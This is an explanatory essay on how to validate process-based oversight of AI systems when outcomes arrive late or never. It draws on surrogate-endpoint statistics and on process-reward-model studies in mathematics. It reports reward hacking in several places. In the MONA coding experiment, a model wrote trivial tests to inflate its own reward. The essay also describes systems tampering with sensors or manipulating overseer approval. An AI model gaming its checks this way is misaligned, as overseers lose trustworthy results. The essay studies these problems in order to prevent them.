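# Validating process-based oversight when outcomes arrive late or never

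## What is process-based oversight, and why is it hard to check?

Process-based oversight means training and supervising AI systems based on the quality of their reasoning. An overseer (a person, another AI model, or both) reads the steps a system took to reach an answer or a plan and rewards or approves the steps that look sound, before anyone knows the outcome. Under outcome-based oversight, the overseer instead rewards the system according to the final result, as when a chess program learns only from its wins and losses.

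*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, makes the case for process-based oversight that later writers have mostly argued with. Ought was then building Elicit, an AI research assistant. In a process-based system, as they define it, people can understand how a task divides into pieces, and they directly supervise the reasoning in each piece. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the components together to improve the final result, whether or not each component still makes sense on its own.

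In their example, a company could train a business adviser on decisions about trades, product launches and hiring, and reward it by the returns that follow, so that it learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight. Or the company could train it to imitate actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining each proposal thoroughly. The company could also mix the two, training the adviser to imitate choices that people made in foresight but using a prediction of long-term business results to break ties between options that look about equally good.

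### Where process ends and outcome begins

In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a writer on AI risk, described process-based supervision as rewarding a system when its plan makes sense and looks good to humans, however well or badly the plan later works. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes (2023) was at first so troubled by this idea that he called the term "almost a shell game", because a written plan is a step toward some goal but also the result of the computation that produced it. Karnofsky granted in his replies to Byrnes, collected in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, that the distinction is not "a totally clean binary". He would call training outcome-based if the update depends on whether the system achieved X, and process-based if it depends on whether the proposed action seems like a well-reasoned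 step toward X.

Under Karnofsky's test, a system may think unobserved for five hours and then propose sending an email. The oversight is process-based as long as the system had no contact with the outside world during those hours and the overseer judges the proposal without learning its results. Ought's version is stricter because it also requires small pieces of reasoning that a person can follow. Karnofsky's test is more useful for studying whether the method works, because it depends on what the overseer knows when judging.

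Between pure foresight and pure hindsight there are several stopping places. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a later form of the idea, listed six ways for an overseer to arrive at a score, roughly from the safest to the least safe. Applied to a business adviser that proposes a first step in launching a product, they come out like this:

1. The overseer imagines running the rest of the launch personally, and approves the step if it would help.
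2. The overseer estimates how useful the step is on the assumption that the AI system will carry on, without seeing what the system does next.
3. The overseer hands that estimate to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a hired research team.
4. The overseer completes the launch, in a realistic simulator or in the real market, and scores the step by the result.
5. The AI system completes the launch in the simulator, and the overseer scores the step by what happened there.
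6. The AI system completes the launch in the real market, and the overseer scores the step by the final reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

The score comes from judgement in the methods up to and including the prediction market, and from simulated or real results in the methods after it. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer's own estimate of a step's usefulness will often be the right choice, because the overseer doesn't need to be able to carry out the whole plan.

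### Two reasons for supervising the process

Ought gives two reasons for preferring process, one of which concerns the tasks AI can help with. Stuhlmüller and Byun want help with forecasts over decades, policy, personal and institutional planning, and AI safety research. They write that gathering outcome data for such work is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Such data are easy to gather for keeping people watching videos, persuading someone in a short conversation, or predicting what will happen in the next thirty minutes. They fear that if AI learns only from outcomes, it will become very good at tasks like these while its help with important questions whose outcomes arrive late lags behind.

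The other reason is safety. Nobody can fully specify a long-term objective, so outcome-based training relies on a proxy measurement, which can look good when the actual outcome is not. A capable enough system will find ways to raise the measurement directly, such as tampering with sensors or corrupting the institution that reports the figures. Training gives the system no incentive to do this if the reward does not depend on events in the world. Karnofsky makes the more modest claim that the only thing left to manipulate is the fairly simple event of a human reading a plan and approving it. A system can still manipulate that approval by learning to write steps that look better than they are.

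Farquhar and colleagues reproduced the safety problem on a small scale in a coding task. A language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote the program, and its reward for the program depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, where the later reward also shapes the earlier step, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. It earned a high reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers gave another copy the same rewards but trained each step only on its own reward. This copy earned a lower reward but did better on the held-back tests. The researchers had designed the task to make this kind of cheating easy to see, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but provides little evidence about how common it is.

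### The obvious test is missing

Ought's first reason creates a difficulty that the essay does not resolve. The natural way to test whether rewarding good steps produces good results is to reward good steps and then measure the results. Researchers can do this in school mathematics, where every problem has a known answer, but there they could also reward correct answers directly. The outcome of a thirty-year forecast arrives too late for researchers either to reward accuracy or to check whether rewarding good steps produced it.

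In an example from Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay, someone wondering whether to take iron supplements could make the question precise, search for studies, keep the randomised trials with a low risk of bias and a similar population, and summarise what remains. Stuhlmüller and Byun add that this is far from a great process. An expert can say that a revised procedure looks more careful, but showing that it gives the right answer more often requires a set of questions with known answers, and a reason to think that the questions without known answers resemble them.

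Ought partly answers this by pointing out that people already trust many conclusions without having seen results for similar tasks. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood. Archaeologists accept a date for the earliest stone tools because they can date the surrounding sediment, using minerals that preserve the state of the Earth's magnetic field. These are good examples, but people had reason to trust the whole, though it was new, because its parts had track records. Engineers had repeatedly tested materials, motors and hinges, and geologists had compared magnetic dating with other methods. It is much less clear that anybody has such a track record for a step such as "this research team is likely to overcome the problem that defeated the last one".

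### Four ways for an outcome to be missing

Outcomes can be unavailable for different reasons, and the remedies differ.

An outcome may arrive late. A health ministry that changes its infant vaccination schedule may have to wait thirty years to learn the full effect on adult disease. That information will come long after the ministry has had to decide, and after the AI system that advised it has gone out of use.

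The outcome may be rare. Suppose a dam has one chance in 10,000 of failing in any given year. Someone who watches a hundred such dams for a year has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. If all hundred were twice as likely to fail, the chance of seeing none would still be 98%. Results arrive every year, but they carry almost no information about which safety reviews were good.

Sometimes people can observe the outcome of only the option they chose. If a surgeon removes a tumour and the patient recovers, no one will ever find out how the same patient would have done with radiotherapy.

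Some outcomes can never be observed. When an archaeologist estimates the date a stone tool was made, the estimate is either close to the true date or not. More evidence may turn up, but no one will be able to check the estimate directly.

### An adviser on research funding

A single example can illustrate all four difficulties. A foundation uses an AI adviser to recommend which research projects to fund, and it learns the results after ten years, if at all. For each proposal, the adviser writes out its reasoning. It might say that the project would develop a cheap blood test for a certain disease, that two earlier attempts failed, and that the new method avoids the flaw that caused those failures. It might then put the chance of success at one in five and conclude that the project is worth its cost. Before the foundation spends anything, an overseer, say a panel of experienced grant officers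 with their own AI tools, checks this reasoning, including whether the two attempts failed for the reason given and whether anything supports the estimate of one in five.

The step score, S, is the overseer's rating of the reasoning in one such attempt. The panel might mark every step from 0 to 10 and take the average, or take the lowest mark if it thinks one flawed step ruins an argument. The target outcome, Y, is the real-world result that finally matters. The foundation might set Y = 1 if other researchers rely on a finding from the project ten years after the grant, and Y = 0 otherwise.

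There is far more data on S than on Y. Suppose the foundation receives 200 proposals a year and funds 20. Within weeks it has 200 step scores. Ten years later it has at most 20 target outcomes to compare them with, all from projects that the adviser or the panel liked, because the foundation can observe a rejected project's Y only if another funder supports it. If one funded project in twenty succeeds in the foundation's sense, a year's grants will produce one success on average and have a more than one-in-three chance of producing none. Even then, the foundation can't observe some of what it cares about, such as how much a later breakthrough owed to a project that seemed to lead nowhere. Validating process-based oversight here means showing, from evidence this limited, that rewarding the adviser for a higher S leads to a higher Y.

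### Objections and replies

One objection is that scarce human supervision may do more good in specifying the outcome better than in improving complicated procedures. Ivan Vendrov made this argument in a comment under Ought's essay. He doubted that process-based systems are easier to understand or make safe as they grow more complex. He wrote that he could probably predict a system's failures better if he knew that training had optimised it for a particular outcome in a particular environment than if it were an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. He thought it was probably also easier to automatically generate inputs that break the trained system, and so to guard against them.

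Nobody in the thread answered Vendrov directly on this point. The closest answer, a reply to a different comment, was that a system trained only on outcomes may misbehave when conditions differ from those in training. Ought concedes that training on the final result can almost always do better on any single measure, and that in computer vision and language processing, systems built from structured parts lost to systems trained on outcomes. Vendrov's advice seems right where results come quickly and the measure is sound. It helps much less with the funding adviser, because the foundation could define "a finding that other researchers rely on" perfectly and still have nothing to train on for ten years.

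Byrnes doubts that a system trained this way could accomplish much. He accepts that the method achieves its narrower safety aim of not rewarding a system for small harmful actions that nobody noticed, but he thinks the loss in capability could be very large or even "potentially infinite". Training pushes the system toward whatever next step would look best in an audit, whether or not it moves the project forward, and he describes three kinds of useful step that this would discourage.

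Some steps depend on context that the overseer lacks. An AI system designing an aeroplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature it used to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the overseer has not been working on the design. The overseer has to identify this proposal as the helpful one among a thousand or a million that look similar, not just confirm that it is reasonable, and an audit that thorough approaches doing the whole project again. Other steps gather information. A system might ask to buy a $225 laser safety standard, saying it is unsure of a rule. The overseer cannot see whether it is unsure, and so ends up rewarding requests that look as if they would settle a doubt. Some other steps are good in ways that no human can see beforehand, like the 37th move in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder.

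Each of these can make S and Y diverge. The funding adviser could score badly for recommending a project whose promise only a specialist would recognise, and score well for proposing a pilot study that resolves nothing. However, Byrnes's claim assumes that future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as a human brain does over a lifetime. He allows that for the systems of 2023 there might have been no disadvantage, or even an advantage. He also worries that good counter-arguments exist and that he did not look hard enough for them.

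Farquhar and colleagues counter that plans are easier to evaluate than to produce and carry out, so an overseer can guide a system toward plans that the overseer could never have devised. In *MONA*, a shorter account of the same work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that a system can come up with a new strategy and explain to people why it would work, and that an overseer's approval can draw on a forecasting exercise or thousands of hours of research. This partly answers the complaint about context, but the added effort moves oversight closer to the burden Byrnes predicted. They concede that a move like AlphaGo's would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with their method, and they do not recommend the method for present systems, whose failures people can still mostly detect and correct. They consider the loss worth accepting once systems are far more capable than their overseers.

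Much then depends on whether evaluating work is easier than producing it when results are slow, and grant-making offers some experience of this. In a separate exchange, the alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested to Karnofsky, who had spent years assessing grantees at the foundation Open Philanthropy, that he must have found work much harder to evaluate properly than it first appeared. Karnofsky was more optimistic. He thought the foundation could hire security experts and tell whether they were improving its security, and that it had a "pretty good (not perfect)" ability to judge whether its farm animal welfare grantees were changing which standards companies follow. But an inspector can visit a farm and see whether it meets a standard, so his confidence about those grantees rests partly on outcomes. It therefore lends little support to judgements about research that will not show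 results for ten years.

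## What must be true for rewarding good steps to improve outcomes?

Even if the foundation's panel can tell sound reasoning from unsound, the foundation still has to decide whether training its adviser to earn higher marks from that panel will lead to better research. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many drug trials measure a surrogate endpoint, an early proxy for the target outcome. Blood pressure, for example, changes within weeks, while the strokes that doctors want to prevent may be years away. The step score S is a proxy in the same sense.

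### Three claims of rising strength

Health technology assessment agencies advise health systems on which treatments to pay for, and grade the evidence for a proxy at three levels. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) describes this framework, which applies fairly directly to step scores.

The weakest claim is that the steps plausibly lead to success. In medicine, this means the proxy lies on the path from the disease to the outcome patients care about. The funding adviser is plausibly more likely to pick a project that works when its recommendation correctly explains why earlier projects failed.

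A stronger claim is that attempts with higher step scores succeed more often, which is an attempt-level association. The medical equivalent is that patients with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes. The foundation could test the claim by comparing the scores of past recommendations with how the projects turned out.

The strongest evidence is a training-level association, meaning that across several changes to training, those that raise step scores also raise success. The equivalent in medicine requires randomised trials that measured both the proxy and the outcome, so that researchers can check whether the treatments that improved the proxy most also improved the outcome most. Agencies give this evidence the most weight. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) quotes British guidance that relying only on the association among patients "is not sufficient".

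The two associations justify different uses of the score. If the adviser stays as it is and its higher-scored recommendations succeed more often, the foundation can fund those and expect to do better than by funding at random. But if the foundation uses S as a reward, training changes the adviser. The foundation then needs to know how that change affects Y, and it can't find out by comparing the recommendations of a single, unchanged adviser.

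### Higher scores and fewer successes

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two associations can differ. Suppose the foundation could learn the result of every recommendation, and far more than one in twenty succeed. The foundation trains the adviser to earn higher step scores, and as a result far more recommendations score high.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
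| Recommendations that score high | 40% | 90% |
| Success among high-scored recommendations | 70% | 50% |
| Success among low-scored recommendations | 40% | 20% |
| Success overall | 52% | 47% |

Overall success falls from 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52% before training to 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47% after it. If the foundation had assumed that the success rate at each score would stay the same, it would have forecast 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%. High-scored recommendations succeed 30 percentage points more often than low-scored ones in both periods, so anyone who checks whether the score predicts success will find that it does both times.

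Better presentation alone would not lower the success rate from 52% to 47%. Suppose the training changed only how the adviser writes, so that 50 of the 60 recommendations that used to score low now score high, but the projects are the same. About 53% of high-scored recommendations would then succeed, as would 40% of low-scored ones. Overall success would stay at 52%, and the only harm to the foundation would be that it believed a false forecast. For success to drop to 47%, the training must also have led the adviser to recommend worse projects, perhaps by favouring those with a long literature to cite over those with better prospects.

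### Prentice's condition

The forecast of 67% would have been right if each score had corresponded to the same chance of success before and after training. The statistician Ross Prentice set out this requirement for medical trials in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). He wanted to call a proxy a "surrogate" only if a test of whether the treatments differ on the proxy was also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. To make this checkable, he required the outcome to be independent of the treatment among patients with the same proxy value.

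Let W stand for the training used, with W = 0 for the old training and W = 1 for the new. Applied to step scores, the condition is:

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Prentice required that, once the foundation knows a recommendation's score, learning which training produced it adds no information about whether the project will succeed. Prentice also required the score to carry some information about the outcome, because otherwise a change in the score would not be evidence of a change in the outcome.

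The condition matters because it leaves training only one route to the outcome. With two score levels, the overall success rate is:

P(Y = 1 | W) = P(Y = 1 | low) + [P(Y = 1 | high) − P(Y = 1 | low)] × P(high | W)

In the formula, training affects only the last factor, the share of recommendations that score high. If high-scored recommendations succeed more often, raising that share must raise the success rate. With the old success rates and 90% of recommendations scoring high, the formula gives 40% + 30% × 0.9 = 67%. The condition fails in the example because high-scored recommendations succeed 70% of the time under the old training and 50% under the new.

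*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022) illustrates the idea with arrows between treatment, proxy and survival. The treatment may affect survival entirely through the proxy, partly through it, or separately from its effect on the proxy. For example, in the last case, a new version of the funding adviser might write more clearly, which raises its scores, and also search a better database of past projects, which raises success. Scores and success would rise together, but the foundation would be wrong to expect further training in clear writing to raise success.

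Prentice's examples suggest other ways the condition could fail. Tumour shrinkage cannot stand in for survival if one of the treatments has life-threatening side effects, because these can kill patients whatever happens to the tumour. Similarly, an adviser trained on S might learn to leave out doubts it would once have mentioned, and the panel would then give a high mark to an argument with an undisclosed flaw. The adviser might also learn which kinds of evidence the panel tends to accept without checking. The condition can also fail because training improves the adviser's judgement in ways the panel does not mark, in which case projects with the same score would succeed more often than before.

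Prentice stressed that a proxy is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when a trial compares blood pressure drugs, but probably not when it compares drugs that lower cholesterol. A step score should likewise be judged for a particular comparison. The same score might be a fair guide for comparing two databases for the adviser to search, but a poor one for comparing an adviser trained on S with one trained in some other way. Prentice hoped that evidence for a proxy would sometimes apply to closely related treatments, but he was "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole idea of using proxies, partly because a large trial had reduced people's blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

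### The surrogate paradox

The fall from 52% to 47% is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which an intervention improves a proxy that is positively related to the outcome but makes the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia named the paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). In the best-known medical case, drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

In AI research, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) gives nearly the same definition. It requires the proxy reward to correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, meaning the way a system behaves before anyone optimises it for the proxy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a system that earns less true reward than the base policy did. By this definition the funding adviser is reward hacking, even if it does nothing that looks like cheating.

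No useful score is safe under every possible change in behaviour. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a proxy "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across all the ways a system could act, including at random, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning it does not distinguish between behaviours. The result covers behaviour that no real training would produce, so it does not show that a particular step score will mislead a particular foundation. But it is consistent with Prentice's point that a proxy can be valid only for a limited set of interventions.

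For a given change in training, three conditions together rule out the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) takes them from earlier work by Parast and colleagues. In terms of step scores they are:

1. Under either training, the chance of success rises with the score.
2. For every possible mark, the new training produces at least as large a share of attempts above that mark as the old training did.
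3. At any given score, attempts under the new training succeed at least as often as attempts under the old training.

The requirement about success at a given score relaxes Prentice's condition by allowing the relation to change for the better. The example of 52% and 47% violates this requirement but not the other two.

Developers usually report the average score, so the requirement about every possible mark is easy to overlook. Suppose that half the adviser's recommendations score 4 out of 10 and half score 10, and that after training they all score 8. Suppose also that a score of 4 always goes with a 10% chance of success, 8 with 20% and 10 with 60%. The average score rises from 7 to 8, but the success rate falls from 35% to 20%. Research funding may work this way if most of the value comes from a few outstanding projects. Prentice's condition holds throughout the example, so it does not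 by itself rule out the paradox. Chen, Geng and Jia had already shown that a proxy can meet his condition, or several later ones, and still give the wrong direction for the effect on the outcome.

### VanderWeele's three questions

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) restates three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed in 2013 for judging the danger of the paradox.

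Training on the proxy S might cause harm that S doesn't measure. The panel marks the argument for the project that the adviser recommends, and never sees the projects that the adviser passed over. Training could therefore teach the adviser to pass over projects whose merits are hard to document. Every argument the panel reads might then improve while the most promising project goes unfunded.

The proxy and the outcome might go together because of a confounder, something that affects both. For example, a mature field has plenty of earlier studies, which make a project easier to argue for and also more likely to work. Scores and success would then both be higher in mature fields, even if a better argument did nothing for any particular project. Training the adviser to argue better would raise scores but not success, and it would reduce success if the adviser shifted effort from comparing projects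 to arguing for them.

Randomised trials do not remove this problem. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) explains that the proxy and the outcome can still share causes when the treatment is randomised, because doctors measure the proxy after the treatment. If the foundation randomly chose which copies of its adviser to train, it would learn how the training affected S, but not whether S affects Y.

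*Might the treatment change the proxy in some cases, while the proxy affects the outcome in others?* Suppose that 80 of every 100 recommendations concern routine extensions of known methods and 20 concern new methods. Routine projects succeed half the time, however good the reasoning. Among the new methods, high-scored recommendations succeed 90% of the time and low-scored ones 10%. Before training, half the recommendations of each kind score high, and 50 projects in 100 succeed. After training, 70 of the 80 routine recommendations score high, but only 5 of the 20 on new methods do. High scores rise from 50 in 100 to 75, while successes fall from 50 to 46. High-scored recommendations still do better than low-scored ones overall, but a foundation that looked at the two kinds separately would notice that scores had dropped for new methods, where they matter. In medicine, Shafie Khorassani and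 colleagues similarly recommend calculating the risk of the paradox separately for patients with different characteristics.

MacCormick and colleagues write that people can have more confidence in the proxy if the answer to all three questions is "probably not". A worrying answer does not prove that the proxy is misleading, and every answer depends on background knowledge of how the treatment works. This dependence makes the questions harder to answer for AI than for drugs. A drug has the same side effects whatever the trial measures, whereas training on S changes the adviser in whatever way raises S, including ways that do nothing for the outcome or damage it. Because nobody knows in advance what the training will change, it is hard to judge that a harmful bypass is unlikely.

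### Testing the condition, and an alternative

Prentice's condition is also hard to use as a test. MacCormick and colleagues call it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, because the proxy must account for the treatment's entire effect. They add that a test can reject a bad proxy but can never confirm a good one, because failing to find a difference does not prove there is none.

This criticism is serious when outcomes are scarce. The foundation would need about 90 high-scored projects from before the training and 90 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in their success rate from 70% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. At 20 grants a year, that is more than four years of grants for each version of the adviser, followed by a ten-year wait for the last results. With only one year's grants from each version, the foundation would probably find no significant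 difference and might wrongly conclude that the score still worked.

A failed test also doesn't prove harm. When training changed only how the adviser wrote, the success rate among high-scored recommendations fell from 70% to about 53%, which violates the condition, even though the same projects succeeded as before. The rate fell because weaker projects had entered the high-scored group. Comparing recommendations with equal scores before and after training therefore may not compare similar projects.

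In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal stratification, an alternative that avoids that comparison. Weir and Taylor explain that under this approach each patient has two potential values of the proxy, one under each treatment, although a trial can reveal only one. For the adviser, S(0) is the score it would earn on a given funding decision under the old training, S(1) is its score under the new training, and Y(0) and Y(1) are the corresponding outcomes. The method requires Y(0) and Y(1) to have the same distribution among decisions where the score would be the same either way, S(0) = S(1) = s. Training may then affect the outcome only where it affects the score.

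This is easier to apply to an AI adviser in one respect, because the foundation can run the old and new versions on the same decision and record both scores, while a doctor can't give the same patient both treatments and compare. The foundation still sees results only for the projects it funds. The requirement also covers only decisions where the score stays the same. It doesn't guarantee that the outcome improves where the new training raises the score, so these proxies can show the paradox too, as Chen, Geng and Jia found.

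### Evidence from more than one change in training

VanderWeele concluded that the best protection comes from comparing effects across many trials. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) likewise reports that methods based on a single trial are not enough. For the adviser, this would mean making, say, a dozen different changes to its training and recording each one's effect on the scores and on success. If the two sets of effects are closely correlated, the foundation can predict a thirteenth change's effect on success from the scores alone. It would need to know only that changes of this kind have reliably moved both together, not whether good reasoning causes success.

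Health agencies have not agreed on how close the fit must be. According to Taylor and colleagues, Germany's assessment institute treats a correlation of at least 0.85 between the effects on the proxy and on the outcome as high. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues show that even a strong correlation can leave some risk of the paradox if the treatments have small effects on the outcome, because a small error could then mean that a predicted benefit is actually a harm. Statisticians therefore also calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the proxy that would predict a real improvement in the outcome. A developer could do the same for step scores and disregard gains below the threshold.

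The evidence also has to come from the same kind of intervention as the one being planned. Taylor and colleagues note that LDL cholesterol is a valid proxy for deaths from heart disease with statins, but appears to predict them less well with fibrates, another class of drug. Evidence from a different class of treatment may not count at the highest level. Results from a dozen changes to the adviser's instructions might therefore be of little use in predicting what will happen when the foundation starts rewarding it for S.

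Often only one earlier case will be available. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) considers one study that measured both the proxy and the outcome, followed by a new study that measured only the proxy. Confirming every protective condition in the earlier study protects the new one only if the proxy relates to the outcome in the same way in both. Hsiao and colleagues think this assumption, called comparability, is unlikely to hold exactly. They generate many possible relations close to the old one, calculate the effect on the outcome under each, and see how far the relation must shift before the effect becomes harmful.

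A rough version of this works for the funding adviser. The forecast of 67% was 15 points above the original 52%, so the training would do harm if success at each score level fell by more than 15 points. In the example it fell by 20. If the training had raised the share of high scores only from 40% to 50%, the forecast would have been 55%, and a fall of more than 3 points would have done harm. A large rise in scores leaves more room for error, but it may also require heavier training, which could shift the relation between scores and success further. The foundation would still have to judge how large a shift is realistic, and it can learn that only from cases where somebody trained a system on step scores and then saw the outcomes.

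## What do tests show on tasks whose answers can be checked?

Most cases where researchers have both scored an AI system's steps and seen the outcomes come from mathematics. A program can instantly compare a final answer with the correct one, so S and Y are both available for every attempt. Training involves more attempts than any panel could read, so researchers train a second model, called a process reward model, to score the steps.

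### Building and using a process reward model

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a language model to grade solutions step by step. Another language model wrote solutions to competition problems, one step per line. Hired labellers marked the steps positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the work they stopped at the first negative step. The grading model learned to predict the mark at the end of each step. It scores a whole solution by multiplying together its probabilities that each step is correct. Five steps at 95% each give a score of 77%, which drops to 24% if one of them falls to 30%.

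Researchers can use these scores to choose among attempts, which is called best-of-N selection. The system writes, say, eight solutions to a problem, and researchers keep the one that the process reward model scores highest. This needs only an attempt-level association. Researchers can also use the scores as a reward, which needs a training-level association.

### Where the step labels come from

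The labels can come from people or a language model judging each step, or from final answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe the usual way to get labels from final answers. A language model completes the solution eight times, starting from the step being labelled. If three completions reach the right answer, the step gets a label of 3/8. A simpler rule labels the step correct if at least one completion succeeds. *LeanPRM* (2026) attributes the method to the cost of human labelling.

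The foundation could not label its adviser's steps this way, because it would have to fund the same project eight times from the same point and wait ten years to count the successes. Labels from continuations require known outcomes, so they are unavailable where process-based oversight is most needed. Developers of AI agents, which complete tasks through many separate actions, also rely on outcomes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that a single action, unlike a step in mathematics, is often not clearly right or wrong, so developers have to estimate its quality from the eventual outcome.

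Even the human labels depended on outcomes. The OpenAI labellers could see the correct final answer, and the researchers mostly gave them solutions with wrong final answers. In the other early study, at DeepMind, the annotators had a complete reference solution. The overseers in both experiments therefore already knew the outcome, but the foundation's panel never will.

### Final answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a language model on grade-school word problems in several ways. One version learned by imitating full solutions written by people, which the researchers count as process-based. Another learned from whichever of its own attempts reached the right final answer. Each version then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers chose among them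 either by taking the most common answer or with the help of a reward model. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right, while a process reward model learns from labelled steps.

| How the system learned | How the researchers chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
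| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then step scores as reward | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Learning from final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitation did, and it needed only a number for each problem, not a full written solution. Rewarding the system for its step scores cut the share of wrong final answers from 14.1% to 12.9%, and from 41.1% to 34.4% when the system gave just one answer. Rewarding it with the outcome reward model's scores did slightly better, at 12.7% and 31.2%.

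Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision, using a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels (about 800,000, compared with fewer than 10,000). They held the system fixed and compared ways to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4%, and majority voting for 69.6%. On 234 recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

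The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller, controlled comparison. They used their large process reward model in place of human labellers and labelled the same solutions in three ways: by marking each step, by passing a solution only if every step was right, and by checking the final answer. Marking each step worked best at every amount of data, and passing or failing whole solutions on their steps came second. The second method probably beat checking answers because it doesn't reward right answers reached through wrong steps. Marking each step does better still because it also shows where the mistake is.

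Lightman and colleagues think the amount of labelling explains why the DeepMind study found so little difference. Their results suggest that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. The explanation is plausible, but they never trained the system on the scores, so their experiment can't show whether the larger advantage of process supervision would remain after such training.

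### Right answers from wrong steps

The last column of the DeepMind table shows how often right answers contained a wrong step, which can't be seen from the final answers alone. When the most common answer was chosen, this happened in about 20% of right answers from the version trained on final answers, against 11% for the version that imitated people. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

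These percentages are rough, because the annotators often disagreed. The 20% figure would be 8% if both annotators had to see an error and 32% if one was enough. Still, the gap remained when an outcome reward model chose the solutions, at 12.4% versus 4.4%.

The outcome reward model also assessed individual steps fairly well. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for its own training labels, which recorded only whether the final answer was right. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other fields, bad behaviour such as manipulating users can improve the measured result.

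Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba showed that even in mathematics, final answers can be a poor test of a process reward model, which checks the steps of a solution. They trained the same base model on labels from three sources and tested each resulting model in two ways. In the first test, the model picked the best of eight solutions. In the second, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The second test is scored out of 100, combining accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions.

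| Source of step labels | Right answers when picking the best of eight | Score for finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that reach the right answer | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model judging each step | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People judging each step | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two measures rank the checkers in opposite order. The differences in the middle column are small, and majority voting beat all three checkers with 66.2%. Still, anyone who validated the checkers by final answers would have seen no reason to prefer human labels, even though those labels produced by far the best judge of reasoning. Similarly, among larger models, a process reward model and an outcome reward model picked right answers at almost the same rate, 69.3% and 68.9%, but scored 78.3 and 38.9 at finding errors.

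Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, which become more common as problems get harder. A strict checker marks such a solution down and loses a right answer, so a lenient checker gains by missing the fault. Among only such solutions, the checker trained on human labels found the error in 38% of cases, averaged over four problem sets, and one trained on public continuation labels found it in 4%. Several published process reward models had also partly turned into outcome reward models, giving their lowest mark to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

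### Step scores as a reward

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the best-known reasoning model of early 2025 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), tried process reward models and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that its developers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also wrote that using a model to give process rewards "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining the reward model takes extra work. They relied instead on fixed rules that matched final answers or ran the code.

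A team's decision to abandon a method is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but the difficulties with defining and judging steps would be worse for a funding adviser than for a mathematics model. An argument that a research team is likely to succeed is much harder to divide into steps. DeepSeek also had correct answers to use instead. When its developers extended training from reasoning tasks to requests of every kind, they added learned reward models based on people's preferences, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

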